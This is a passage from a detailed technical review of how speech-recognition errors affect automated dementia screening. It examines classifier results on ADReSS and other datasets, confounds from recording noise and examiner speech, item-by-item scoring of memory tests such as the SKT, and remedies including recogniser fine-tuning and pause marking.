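It is also unclear how much accuracy a clinic would lose with good modern recordings. Braun and colleagues measured a WER of 12% for German picture descriptions, about a third of the rates for most of the results in the table, but they classified only the ASR transcripts and not the human ones for comparison. The loss should be smaller when there are fewer errors, but Heitz and colleagues' results for Whisper suggest that it may not shrink in proportion.

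Researchers now have better data for measuring the lost accuracy. *PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 400 people in Britain, made remotely on laptops and tablets and supplied with manual transcripts. The 400 include 150 people with MCI, a group that ADReSS leaves out. But only ten of the 80 people in the fixed test set have dementia, so each additional missed case lowers sensitivity for dementia by ten percentage points. Testing on each part of the 400 in turn, as Heitz and colleagues did with ADReSS, would give a more precise estimate.

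## Can recognition errors make the classifier look better?

In some experiments, classifiers scored higher on ASR transcripts than on manual ones. The gains were small, and the best-known one amounts to about two people out of 48. Dementia may well change speech in ways that cause recognition errors, which a classifier can then use. But no study has ruled out luck, different recording conditions for patients and controls, or clues from the examiner's speech as explanations for the gains.

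### Better results from worse transcripts

The best evidence that errors help comes from a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues on ADReSS. They produced 20 sets of transcripts using four versions of Wav2vec2 and one of HuBERT, each with and without extra training on picture descriptions, and with and without a language model. For each set, they trained BERT on the 108 training speakers and tested it on the other 48, so the training and test transcripts contained the same kinds of errors.

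Most sets of automatic transcripts gave better results than manual transcripts. The best results came from a large Wav2vec2 with both the extra training and the language model. Its WER was 36.1%, yet BERT reached an accuracy of 86.7% and an AUC of 0.903 on its transcripts, compared with 82.6% and 0.873 on manual transcripts. HuBERT had the lowest WER, at 28.5%, but its transcripts did not give the best classification. Even the recogniser with the highest WER, 55.9%, lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

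The idea predates these recognisers. *Detecting Dementia from Face-Related Features with Automated Computational Methods* describes a 2017 comparison by Weiner, Engelbart and Schultz, who found that transcription quality alone was a reliable sign of dementia. Features from their ASR transcripts worked as well as or slightly better than those from manual transcripts. *A Review of Automated Speech and Language Features* (2019) also suggests that some features may work better when patients' speech is poorly recognised.

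In their 2025 comparison of 18 recognisers, Liu and colleagues looked for the same effect on a larger scale. They used each recogniser as supplied and again after training it on other people's picture descriptions, which gave 36 transcripts per speaker. They then classified the transcripts in three ways, training each classifier ten times and averaging its accuracy on the 48 test speakers:

| Input to the classifier | Manual | Best ASR | Average ASR | ASR sets that beat manual |
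|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 linguistic features | 79.2% | 85.4% | 77.2% | 10 of 36 |
| BERT vectors | 81.7% | 84.6% | 78.9% | 7 of 36 |
| Both combined | 80.4% | 82.5% | 76.4% | 4 of 36 |

Some ASR transcripts gave better results than the manual ones, and Liu and colleagues conclude that errors may provide useful clues. On average, however, ASR transcripts scored two to four points lower with all three classifiers.

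### How an error could become a sign of disease

A recognition error can help a classifier if it is more common in one group than in the other. For an error E, such as a non-word in the transcript, the odds of dementia change as follows:

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E | patient) / P(E | control)

Suppose non-words appear in 60% of patients' transcripts and 40% of controls'. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a non-word raises the probability of dementia from 50% to 60%. The classifier can use non-words this way without any information about what the speaker said or why the recogniser failed.

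The classifier can learn this ratio only if its training transcripts contain the errors. In an earlier study, *The Far Side of Failure* (2022), Li and colleagues trained the classifier on manual transcripts and used ASR transcripts only for testing. They found that more errors did not necessarily mean lower accuracy. But a classifier trained this way can't learn that errors like "pookies" are more common among patients, because manual transcripts don't contain them. An error can affect its result only by making the text look more, or less, like a manual transcript of a patient's speech.

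In Kang and colleagues' test, which used the same mismatched design, recognition errors led the classifier to flag three more patients but also three more healthy people. The errors made both groups look more impaired rather than helping the classifier tell them apart.

Matched training does let the classifier use errors, and Li and colleagues looked for signs that it had. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of the transcript:

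prediction = average prediction + sum of the words' contributions

Non-words, misspellings and single letters tended to move the prediction towards dementia, while correctly transcribed phrases about the picture tended to move it away. Phrases about the overflowing sink moved it away the most, with a total contribution of −1.83. The classifier therefore still relied heavily on what people said about the picture.

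One patient's results illustrate how a more accurate transcript could hurt classification. The patient scored 10 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, but BERT labelled them healthy from the manual transcript. With HuBERT's uncorrected output, the predicted probability of dementia was 0.505, just enough for the right label. Adding a language model made the transcript more accurate, but the probability fell to 0.026. Li and colleagues retrained BERT for each kind of transcript, so the corrected spelling may not be the only reason for the change. They also chose only three people for this analysis, too few to show a general pattern.

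Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, "asymmetric biases", in which errors change patients' transcripts differently from controls'. Compared with the manual transcripts, the ASR transcripts of patients had fewer words, shorter sentences and higher shares of fillers and repetitions, all of which exaggerate known signs of the disease.

To see whether the classifier used these features, they compared its attention scores, which show how strongly it links each feature to BERT's vectors. Word count, sentence length, fillers and repetitions all had higher scores with ASR transcripts. But attention scores don't show that a feature improved the result. The comparison also used only the best of the ten training runs for each kind of transcript, which classified 42 and 40 of the 48 people correctly (87.5% and 83.3%).

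### Fewer errors usually gave better results

In Liu and colleagues' results, BERT tended to be less accurate on transcripts with more errors, which is evidence against errors being the source of the gain. Across their 36 sets of transcripts, WER and BERT's accuracy had a correlation of −0.62, and each ten-point fall in WER went with a rise of about 1.6 points in accuracy. Extra training lowered the WER of all 18 recognisers and raised accuracy for 16 of them.

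The transcripts that beat the manual ones were also mostly among the most accurate. With BERT, four of the five sets with the lowest WERs did better than manual transcripts, compared with only three of the other 31. The exception was the set with the lowest WER, from Whisper-large-v3 after extra training. It gave a classification accuracy of 79.2% at a WER of 26.4%, while the previous version, Whisper-large-v2, gave 84.6% at a WER of 28.7%. The five-point difference between these similar recognisers could easily be chance, since it amounts to fewer than three people.

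These figures are evidence against the idea that a clinic could gain by choosing a worse recogniser. Some errors could still help the classifier, because extra training of the recogniser may remove mostly random mistakes and leave those that dementia causes.

In other experiments with matched training, classifiers did worse with ASR transcripts than with manual ones. Heitz and colleagues found this for BERT with every recogniser they tested. *Multi-Modal Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech and Text* (2020) reports that a model trained on ASR transcripts was 7.8% less accurate than one trained on manual transcripts. It attributes the loss partly to missing punctuation and partly to recognisers correcting the patients' speech errors.

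### The best of many transcripts

Anyone who tries 20 kinds of transcript on the same 48 people and reports the best will usually find one that beats the manual transcripts, even if all are equally good. If the results are independent, the expected lead of the best over the manual transcripts is roughly:

expected lead ≈ 1.87 × √(c / 2n)

Here n is the number of people tested, and c is the share whom the classifier labels correctly with one kind of transcript and incorrectly with another. The factor 1.87 is the average of the largest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution. With n = 48 and c = 1/6, the share in Kang and colleagues' test, the expected lead is 7.8 percentage points. The actual lead in the 2024 experiment was 4.1 points.

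This calculation overstates the role of luck. The recognisers were closely related, so their results were not independent. Li and colleagues also averaged each result over 100 training runs, which removes some of the randomness. But about half of the 7.8 points would be enough to explain the whole gain.

A low baseline could explain why most of the 20 sets beat the manual transcripts, because all 20 comparisons share it, whereas luck in picking the winning set could not. The manual results, 0.826 and 0.873, are identical to those Balagopalan and colleagues published in 2020 for BERT on this test set. Li and colleagues appear to have compared 100 new runs per recogniser with these earlier results, although differences in text preparation or training could also have affected the baseline. In the cross-validation by Heitz and colleagues, BERT had an AUC of 0.899 on manual transcripts, almost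 the same as the winning ASR result. Training BERT 100 times on manual transcripts prepared in the same way would give a fairer baseline.

The narrow confidence intervals in the 2024 experiment don't settle the matter either. Li and colleagues calculated them from the 100 runs:

95% interval = mean ± 1.98 × s / √100

Here s is the standard deviation between runs. If s were three percentage points, the interval would be ±0.6 points. With 10,000 runs it would shrink to ±0.06, but the test would still involve the same 48 people. The interval measures uncertainty about the average result for these speakers, not about how the classifier would do on others. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.903 measured on 24 patients and 24 controls has a standard error of about 0.05, larger than the gain of 0.03.

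### A quiet voice or a distant microphone?

Even a real gain in accuracy might come from poor audio rather than the disease. Li and colleagues noticed that their recognisers sometimes produced only a stray letter, such as "i" or "a", for a whole stretch of audio. All transcripts with this kind of output moved the prediction towards dementia. The researchers listened to these stretches and found most of them nearly inaudible, with very quiet speech and a lot of noise.

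The stray letters have two plausible explanations. People with dementia may speak more quietly, as they did in the study of Alexa commands by Cohn and colleagues, in which case the letters are a crude measure of a real symptom. Or the patients may have sat further from the microphone or turned away from it. Li and colleagues mention both possibilities and suggest that turning away may itself be related to dementia, since a confused or distracted person might do it more often. A classifier could learn from the stray letters in either case, but they would disappear in a clinic that used a headset microphone.

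The ADReSS organisers' noise reduction may have made the problem worse. Heitz and colleagues found that it had removed some of the participants' speech. They also heard faint voices from people far from the microphone. If the noise reduction removed more speech from quiet speakers, and more of the quiet speakers were patients, the patients' transcripts would have had extra deletions.

### Telling patients from controls by the silences

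Background noise can identify the patients in the Pitt corpus without any speech at all. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, the researchers cut out the silent parts of each recording, joined them together and trained Wav2vec2 to classify the result. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but in fact responded to its trainer's body language. They ran the same test on the ADReSS and ADReSSo recordings, and on Mandarin picture descriptions from a hospital in Shanghai:

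| Recordings | Accuracy, whole recording | Accuracy, silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise reduction and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% |

Cleaning removed most of the clue in the original Pitt recordings. With only 150 recordings, the ADReSS result is close enough to 50% that it could be guessing. The ADReSSo result is harder to dismiss, because guessing would rarely score 61.3% on 235 recordings.

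Although a classifier can get little from the cleaned silences in ADReSS, noise in the original recordings could still affect the results through recognition errors. Cleaning can't restore words that noise has covered or noise reduction has removed, so the patients' transcripts may still have more gaps than the controls', even if the silences sound the same for both groups. Nobody has tested whether differences in the original noise explain which words the recognisers got wrong on ADReSS.

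Jouaiti and Ma checked five other clinical speech datasets for similar problems. The datasets covered depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and dysarthria, but not dementia. They trained the same type of classifier separately on the full recordings, on the silences and on just the first second, which often contained no speech. In TORGO, a dysarthria dataset, the classifier using Wav2vec2 vectors had an F1 of 0.90 on the silences and 0.87 on the full recordings. In the stuttering dataset, which has no healthy speakers, a classifier trained only on silence identified where a recording was made with an F1 of 0.89.

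The audit is a good reason to check for such clues, but it can't show how large the problem is. TORGO has 15 speakers, so a test set of 20% contains only three. In the depression dataset, 76% of participants are not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on the F1 measure used. Several of the scores for that dataset are no better. In one of the two Parkinson's datasets, Wav2vec2 vectors gave much lower scores from silence than from full recordings (0.46 against 0.74). Jouaiti and Ma also say that they don't attribute all of the classifiers' performance to such artefacts.

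### The examiner's words as a clue

The examiner's speech can also reveal the diagnosis, and a recogniser transcribes it along with the participant's unless someone removes it. Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, separated the two voices in the ADReSSo training recordings. Their best classifier was right for 82.5% of people from the participant's speech alone and 85.5% from the whole recording. The examiner's speech alone gave 77.8%.

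The examiner's words, as transcribed by Amazon's recogniser, gave 70.6%. The higher figure came from the sound and timing of the examiner's speech, so Pérez-Toro and colleagues suspect that recording conditions contributed. The number and length of the examiner's turns also differed between patients and controls. An examiner may unintentionally give clues by helping a struggling patient. The researchers didn't know whether the examiners had been told the diagnosis.

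The mere presence of the examiner's voice may sometimes have been a clue to the diagnosis. According to the paper, eight recordings had no labelled examiner speech, but its percentages fit a group of 153 people: all 87 patients and 66 of the 79 controls. If these are the people whose recordings included examiner speech, the examiner spoke to every patient during the task but not to 13 of the controls.

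Samanta's word-counting classifier, trained on the same ADReSSo recordings, gave a lot of weight to words from the examiner's standard instruction. "Going" had the largest coefficient of all (+0.172), and those for "tell" (+0.121) and "picture" (+0.113) were larger in magnitude than the one for "cookie" (−0.091). Positive coefficients point towards dementia. Patients also say "going", so the prompts may not explain all of its weight, but few people describing a kitchen scene would say "tell". Rerunning the classifier without the examiner's speech would show how much of its accuracy depends on these words.

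Heitz and colleagues ran this kind of test on ADReSS. Their main experiment left the examiner out, and an appendix gives the AUC with the examiner's speech included:

| Transcripts | BERT, without examiner | BERT, with examiner | Forest, without examiner | Forest, with examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.899 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.886 |
| Google Chirp | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Wav2vec2 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.860 | 0.797 |
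| Whisper | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.848 | 0.816 |

Including the examiner's speech improved BERT's results on all three kinds of ASR transcript and made them worse on manual transcripts. BERT's average loss from using ASR fell from 0.080 to 0.043, so including that speech would have hidden almost half of the loss. The random forest's average loss doubled from 0.030 to 0.061. One possible reason is that the examiner's prompts distort features such as sentence length and word counts, while BERT can recognise the prompts themselves.

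This makes it hard to interpret studies that report a gain from ASR without removing the examiner's speech. Heitz and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Yi Wang and colleagues, which combined BERT with a related language model and did better on ASR transcripts than on manual ones. The examiner's prompts are less likely to explain the gains found by Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, because both teams used timestamps to cut the recordings down to the participants' speech.

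The problem also occurs outside dementia research. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) tested two families of models on three sets of depression interviews. Models given only the interviewer's prompts often did as well as or better than those given only the participant's answers.

### An experiment that could separate disease from artefact

Some errors probably come from patients' speech, because Whisper made more errors on patients' picture descriptions even when Braun and colleagues recorded everyone on identical tablets in quiet rooms. It is unknown whether these errors would give a classifier any information that an accurate transcript wouldn't.

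A direct test would record each person with two microphones at once, one clipped to the collar and one across the room. The speaker and the words are then identical in both recordings, and only the sound quality differs. Researchers would transcribe both by software and by hand, train a classifier on each kind of transcript and compare the results:

- If the useful errors come from the disease, ASR transcripts should beat manual ones even when everyone wears the close microphone.
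- If they come from recording conditions, the gain should disappear with the close microphone, and healthy people should look more impaired when the classifier gets their distant recording.

A cheaper version could use existing audio. Researchers could lower the volume and add noise to a random half of each group's recordings, then check whether the classifier's scores vary with the diagnosis or with the added noise. They could also train it on recordings from one clinic and test it on those from another, where any accidental link between noise and diagnosis would probably differ. Either version should include the checks Jouaiti and Ma recommend, such as classifying the silences alone, and should leave out the examiner's voice.

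The test would need far more people than ADReSS has. If one label in six changes between manual and ASR transcripts, detecting the gain of 4.1 percentage points that Li and colleagues reported in their 2024 experiment would require about 770 people. The German recordings include 149 people who are either healthy controls or have dementia, which is only enough to detect a gain of about nine points or more at the same rate of changed labels.

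## What happens when a test is scored item by item?

Many standard memory and language tests need no classifier. The examiner counts correct answers, such as objects named, animals listed or story details remembered, and compares the total with a cut-off. When software does the counting, the speaker usually loses a point for each correct word the recogniser misses. Some of these tests remain almost as accurate with automatic transcription, while others become unreliable, especially for healthy people who answer quickly.

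### One lost word, one lost point

In one common test, people name as many animals as they can in a minute, and repeats don't count. Suppose two recognisers transcribe the same short answer:

| Transcript | Text | WER | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | dog cat horse cow pig um goat sheep cat lion tiger | – | 9 |
| Recogniser A | dog cat horse cow big um coat sheep cat lion tiger | 18% | 7 |
| Recogniser B | dog cat horse cow pig goat sheep lion tiger | 18% | 9 |

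Each recogniser made two errors in 11 words. Recogniser A replaced two animal names with other words, which lowered the speaker's score by two points. Recogniser B missed only a filler and a repeat, which didn't affect the score.

The program in *Automated Evaluation of Standardized Dementia Screening Tests* (2022) scores such a list by reducing each word to its base form, checking in a database of word meanings that it is an animal, and removing duplicates. Some programs also accept close matches. For the German PARLO recordings, Braun and colleagues required a match of at least 85% relative to word length. At that threshold, a single wrong letter is accepted only in words of seven letters or more, so "elephamt" would count as "elephant" but "big" would not count as "pig".

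Recognition errors nearly always lower the score. Gordon and Wais (2025), in *Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Transcription in a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Older Adults*, tested Apple's recogniser on 223 people aged 60 to 85 with no history of neurological disorder. The average animal score was 16.7 from the automatic transcripts and 18.4 after a person corrected them. Some of the loss came from the scoring program, which, for example, did not count "human" as an animal.

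Gordon and Wais conclude that the errors were too small to matter in practice. They calculate that losing 2.5 animals would lower a person's score by half a standard deviation relative to people of the same age, sex and education, and the average loss was only 1.7. But the standard error they report implies that the losses had a standard deviation of about 1.8 animals, so perhaps a quarter of participants lost three or more. New norms could adjust for the average loss, but not for this variation between people.

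### The SKT at a German memory clinic

*Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2025) studied a whole test battery, the Syndrom-Kurz-Test (SKT), which has nine short subtests. The memory subtests count how many of 12 objects the person fails to recall or recognise. The attention subtests measure how many seconds, up to 60, the person needs for tasks such as reading numbers or counting symbols. Examiners convert each result to a score of 0 to 3, adjusted for age and IQ, and add up the scores. A total of 0 to 4 means no impairment, 5 to 8 means MCI and 9 or more means dementia.

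The researchers used recordings of 158 patients from routine care in Nuremberg, all wearing surgical masks and some speaking strong dialects. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the seven subtests that involve speech. A program then looked for the expected words and, in the timed subtests, took the time of the last correct one as the score. The table gives the correlation between the program's scores and the experts', first with manual transcripts and then with Whisper's:

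| Subtest | Unimpaired (68) | MCI (44) | Dementia (46) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.70 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Delayed recall of objects | 0.87 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.91 | 0.97 → 0.95 |
| Counting symbols | 0.61 → 0.28 | 0.82 → 0.41 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.79 → 0.47 |
| Reading letters (interference test) | 0.58 → 0.18 | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.74 |

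In the letter-reading subtest, Whisper's correlation was 0.74 for the whole sample but only 0.18 for unimpaired people. Its WER on unimpaired people's letters was 105%, compared with 53% for people with MCI and 63% for those with dementia. Healthier people read the letters quickly and fluently, and the unusual sequence caused Whisper to output repeated text that nobody had said. More impaired people paused between letters, which made the letters easier to recognise.

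Agreement can also be higher for impaired people because they say less. A patient who recalls no objects gets the same score from the expert and the program, since there are no words for the recogniser to miss.

Some weak results have causes other than high WER. In the subtest where people pick out the objects they saw earlier, unimpaired speakers had the lowest WER of the three groups (30%) but also the lowest correlation (0.42). Manual transcripts raised the correlation only to 0.49. Three people had pointed at objects instead of naming them. Others had named objects to say they had not seen them, and the program counted those objects as correct answers.

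Delayed recall scored better than immediate recall by the same margin with manual transcripts as with Whisper, which lowered both correlations by just 0.02. These figures don't support Braun and colleagues' further argument that delayed recall scored better because people remember fewer objects after a delay, which gives the recogniser fewer chances to fail.

### How a strong correlation hides weak agreement

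A correlation depends on how much people differ as well as on how accurate the scoring is. If scoring errors are unrelated to the true scores, the correlation between automatic and true scores is:

r = √(V / (V + E))

V is the variance of the true scores, and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose healthy people name 20 animals on average and patients name 10, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group, and the scoring errors also have a standard deviation of 3. Within either group, r = √(9/18) = 0.71. If the two groups are the same size, combining them raises V from 9 to 34, because their averages are far apart. This raises r to √(34/43) = 0.89, even though the scoring is no more accurate.

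Much of the 0.89 comes from telling clearly healthy people apart from clear patients, which is easy. Screening has to separate people near the cut-off, whose true scores differ less, so the same errors matter more.

The formula also makes the SKT result harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues formed the groups using the experts' SKT totals, so unimpaired people could differ by only four points, while the dementia range runs from 9 to 27. The narrow range alone lowers the correlation for unimpaired people, which was weaker even with manual transcripts (0.70, against 0.87 for dementia). The change in correlation from manual to automatic transcripts within each group better measures the harm from recognition errors. It was 0.19 for unimpaired people, 0.04 for those with MCI and 0.05 for those with dementia.

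Whisper therefore lowered the correlations mainly for unimpaired people, and almost all of the drop came from counting and letter reading. In the other five subtests, this group's correlations were either higher with Whisper than with manual transcripts or at most 0.07 lower. Performance in a clinic may be somewhat worse, because the researchers chose the best way of preparing the audio for each subtest and group after seeing the results. A clinic couldn't choose by group, because it doesn't know in advance which group a patient belongs to.

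Correlation also doesn't detect errors that lower everyone's score by the same amount. In 2013, *Administration of Neuropsychological Tests Using Interactive Voice Response Technology in the Elderly* reported a correlation of 0.89 between a clinician's scores and an automated telephone system's scores on a fruit-naming test. The two scores were identical for only 41% of people, and the system's average score was one fruit lower than the clinician's.

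### Do healthy people lose more points?

A Dutch study supports the idea that fast, fluent answers cause recognition errors. In *The Reliability and Clinical Validation of Automatically-Derived Verbal Memory Features*, Possemis, ter Huurne and colleagues (2024) asked 138 memory-clinic patients to recall a list of 15 words five times. The software missed an average of seven words per person, out of a possible 75, but it missed more than 14 for 13 people who had spoken very quietly or recalled the words quickly without pausing. They lost at least seven words more than average, about half the difference between the average automatic scores of unimpaired and impaired people (37.6 and 24.1).

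The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which also falls when one scorer consistently gives lower scores. It was 0.77 for people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment, and 0.88 for those with MCI or dementia. The confidence intervals were so wide (0.09–0.91 and 0.10–0.96) that the difference could easily be due to chance.

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Singh, Tenali and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in 162 American recordings transcribed with WhisperX. When people named animals and vegetables, correcting the transcripts changed the word count by an average of 3.9% for healthy people and 9.1% for those with MCI. When they named words beginning with a given letter, the changes were 8.4% and 18.0%.

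The two patterns would affect screening differently because missed words make anyone look more impaired. In a healthy person they can cause a false alarm, while in a patient they push the score toward the correct label. In Singh and colleagues' animal and vegetable lists, the errors widened the gap between the groups from 8.4 words to 9.0. Which group loses more words probably depends on the task and on how quickly people answer, so a clinic can't assume that the errors will make correct results more likely.

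### More errors than words

In the follow-up paper *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the scores of the same 158 people. On the symbol-counting task, WER was 103% with Whisper-small and 123% with the much larger Whisper-large-v3. Many people count silently for long stretches, and Whisper filled the pauses with invented words. An invented number can be mistaken for the last correct word and add many seconds to the score.

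The correction model receives the program's score together with the sound vectors from Whisper's encoder. It learns from the experts' scores how to adjust the result. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the people, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups. These are the typical errors with Whisper-large-v3 (root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses):

| Subtest | Transcript score | Sound vectors alone | Both combined |
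|---|---|---|---|
| Counting symbols (seconds) | 8.12 | 5.16 | 3.70 |
| Reading letters (seconds) | 5.94 | 4.09 | 4.25 |
| Immediate recall (objects) | 0.84 | 1.70 | 0.76 |
| Delayed recall (objects) | 0.82 | 1.96 | 0.75 |
| Recognising objects (objects) | 2.12 | 2.45 | 1.63 |

The correction more than halved the error for counting and raised the correlation with the experts' scores from 0.78 to 0.94. It barely helped with the two recall subtests, where the transcript scores were already good, and the correlations for those subtests fell slightly. Sound vectors alone worked well for the timed subtests, where completion time can be estimated without knowing exactly what someone said. They worked poorly for recall, where counting the objects someone remembered requires knowing their words.

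A second model estimated the SKT total from the seven spoken subtests, without the two that involve moving number tokens. Its correlation with the experts' totals reached 0.95, and its typical error was 1.7 points, which is large given that the MCI range covers only four scores. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, about 27% of people with a true total of 6 or 7 would get a result outside the MCI range.

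The follow-up gives correlations only for the whole sample, so it doesn't show how much the correction model helped unimpaired people. The 2025 study does give this breakdown, for a simpler set of repairs. Braun and colleagues changed how the program timed the counting task, used a grammar-restricted recogniser for the letters, and had a language model remove objects that people had named but rejected. The correlation for unimpaired people rose from 0.51 to 0.68, close to the 0.70 for manual transcripts. Their correlation for letter reading rose from 0.18 to 0.91, but the researchers caution that this result depended on examiners helping people produce the letters. Their correlation for counting hardly improved (0.28 to 0.29).

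Language models can also predict what a misheard word should have been. Singh and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical language model, to correct words that their scoring program had rejected. Their instructions give the example of changing "back" to "lack" in a list of words beginning with L. The corrections brought the results 14% closer to those from manual scoring. But the model doesn't have access to the recording, so if the patient did say "back", they get a point for a mistake.

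### Animal naming and picture description

A fairly high WER can be acceptable for ordinary word lists. On the PARLO recordings, Whisper's WER was about 18% for both naming tasks, yet scores from its transcripts correlated with scores from manual transcripts at 0.99 for naming animals and 0.92 for naming 15 drawings of objects. Braun and colleagues scored both kinds of transcript with the same program, so, unlike the SKT comparison with experts, these correlations don't reflect mistakes in the program's word lists.

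PARLO's correlations also cover the whole sample, from healthy people to those with dementia. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.99 means the error variance is 2% of the variance in true scores. Even if the variance in true scores within a group were half the overall variance, the correlation within that group would still be 0.98. The correlation of 0.92 for object naming is less reassuring. Healthy people probably name nearly all 15 drawings, so their scores vary little. If the variance in their true scores is a tenth of the overall variance, the correlation among them would be only 0.60.

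By the same reasoning, if animal naming separated patients from controls with an AUC of 0.85 using manual transcripts, errors of this size would lower the AUC by less than 0.01. In the two larger comparisons of manual and automatic transcripts of picture descriptions, the loss was 0.03 to 0.08. This rough comparison suggests that recognition errors affect animal naming less, even though each missed animal lowers the score by a point. But much of the difference could come from the recordings, because PARLO's are newer and clearer than those in ADReSS.

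Tolerance of errors is not the only reason to choose a task. Braun and colleagues also gave Whisper's PARLO transcripts to Mistral 3.1, an open language model that can read images, and asked it to label each person as healthy, MCI or dementia without any training on the task. They averaged the share of correct labels over the three groups, so guessing would give 33%:

| Material given to the model | Original task only | With recall from memory added |
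|---|---|---|
| Story | 42.7% | 59.3% |
| Picture | 45.6% | 66.0% |

The speech recognizer's word error rate (WER) was almost twice as high when people retold the story as when they read it aloud, but adding the retelling still improved the result by 17 percentage points. A clinic that chose the task with the lowest WER would have picked reading aloud, which gave the model the least information about memory.

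Examiners normally score story recall by counting key details. Comparing the overall meaning of the retelling with the original should make single errors less costly. Skirrow, Meszaros and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of a Remote and Fully Automated Story Recall Task*, did this by turning both texts into vectors with BERT and measuring the angle between them:

similarity = (a·b) / (||a|| × ||b||)

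Here a and b are the vectors for the story and the retelling. In 151 people who used their own phones or tablets at home, WER was 9% for unimpaired participants and 13% for those with MCI or mild Alzheimer's disease. The scores separated the groups with an effect size of 1.54 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUC of 0.86. The researchers had manual transcripts but did not report how well scores based on them separated the groups. They acknowledge that unclear speech may have contributed to the difference. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures* uses the same method to score short stories retold on a smartphone.

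Researchers could use PARLO to compare the kinds of test more fairly. It has animal lists, picture descriptions and retold stories from largely the same people, all with manual transcripts, so they could measure how much diagnostic accuracy each task loses when Whisper transcripts replace the manual ones.

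## What reduces the effect of recognition errors?

Training a recogniser on dementia speech or combining several recognisers can remove roughly 40% of transcript errors, but the main tests of these remedies did not include a dementia classifier. Marking pauses in the transcript and giving the classifier the audio as well as the text have raised screening accuracy in some studies, though the classifier usually got only a few more people right in a small test group. Checks for poor recordings and uncertain outputs can filter out unreliable results, but they probably exclude impaired people more often than healthy people. A clinic can combine any of these remedies with training its classifier on ASR transcripts.

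### Training a recogniser on dementia speech

Akinrintoyo and colleagues built WhisperD by training Whisper further on 11.4 hours of speech from people with dementia. The recordings came from the Pitt corpus, a smaller collection and five people's sessions with a robot. They removed the interviewers' speech and split the audio into clips of up to 30 seconds. They also added "um" and "uh" to Whisper's token vocabulary and kept these fillers in the training transcripts.

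To measure the effect on fillers, they used the filler inclusion rate:

filler inclusion rate = fillers correctly transcribed / fillers spoken

This rate ignores fillers that the recogniser adds where nobody said one, so the researchers also calculated F1, which falls when there are many false fillers. These are the results for test speakers whose voices were not in the training data:

| Size of Whisper | WER before | WER after | Fillers kept before | Fillers kept after | Filler F1 after |
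|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 89% | 50% | 7% | 42% | 0.57 |
| Base | 81% | 43% | 6% | 33% | 0.46 |
| Small | 48% | 28% | 5% | 72% | 0.76 |
| Medium | 39% | 24% | 4% | 70% | 0.73 |

The medium version's inclusion rate and F1 together imply that about three-quarters of the fillers in its output were real.

Akinrintoyo and colleagues didn't test a classifier, so their results can't show whether WhisperD improves screening. They also describe training and testing WhisperD only on people with dementia. A recogniser used for screening has to transcribe healthy people too, and one trained to transcribe fillers might add them to fluent speech, which would make healthy speakers look more impaired.

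The best evidence on classification comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained 18 recognisers on picture descriptions. Across these recognisers, BERT's accuracy rose by about 1.6 points for each ten-point fall in WER. At that rate, the 15-point fall in medium Whisper's WER would raise accuracy by 2.4 points, or about one more person in 48 correctly classified.

Extra training may help less when the speech differs from the training recordings. The test speakers for WhisperD and for Liu and colleagues came from the Pitt corpus, as did much or all of the training speech, so the recognisers could learn the words people use to describe the Cookie Theft picture. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic* (2025) tested recognisers on older Dutch adults talking to a health chatbot, and general multilingual models did better than models trained specifically on older people's Dutch. A clinic should compare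 a specially trained recogniser with a current general one on its own tasks. A clinic that trains its own recogniser can include recordings from several tasks. *Leveraging Cascaded Binary Classification and Multimodal Fusion for Dementia Detection* (2025) trained Whisper-large-v3 on recordings from three.

### Marking the pauses

Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues restored pauses to the transcript by writing them as punctuation. They removed the original punctuation, used the time of each word to measure the gaps between words, and ignored gaps shorter than 0.05 seconds. They sorted the rest into three lengths, each with its own mark made up of commas or dots:

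- Short pauses lasted less than 0.5 seconds.
- Medium pauses lasted 0.5 to 2 seconds.
- Long pauses lasted more than 2 seconds.

With these marks, the neural network correctly classified 40 of the 48 people in the ADReSS test set from Whisper-large transcripts, up from 36 (accuracy rose from 0.750 to 0.833). It correctly identified three more patients and one more control. On manual transcripts, the number of people it classified correctly rose from 38 to 41. The marks therefore helped mainly by adding information that both kinds of transcript lacked, and only slightly by compensating for recognition errors.

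Two simpler classifiers received the speech rate and the number, average length and total length of the pauses instead of marks. Their accuracy also rose on both kinds of transcript. The consistency is encouraging, but all these comparisons use nearly the same 48 people. In Soroski and colleagues' memory-clinic recordings, marking pauses and fillers made little difference.

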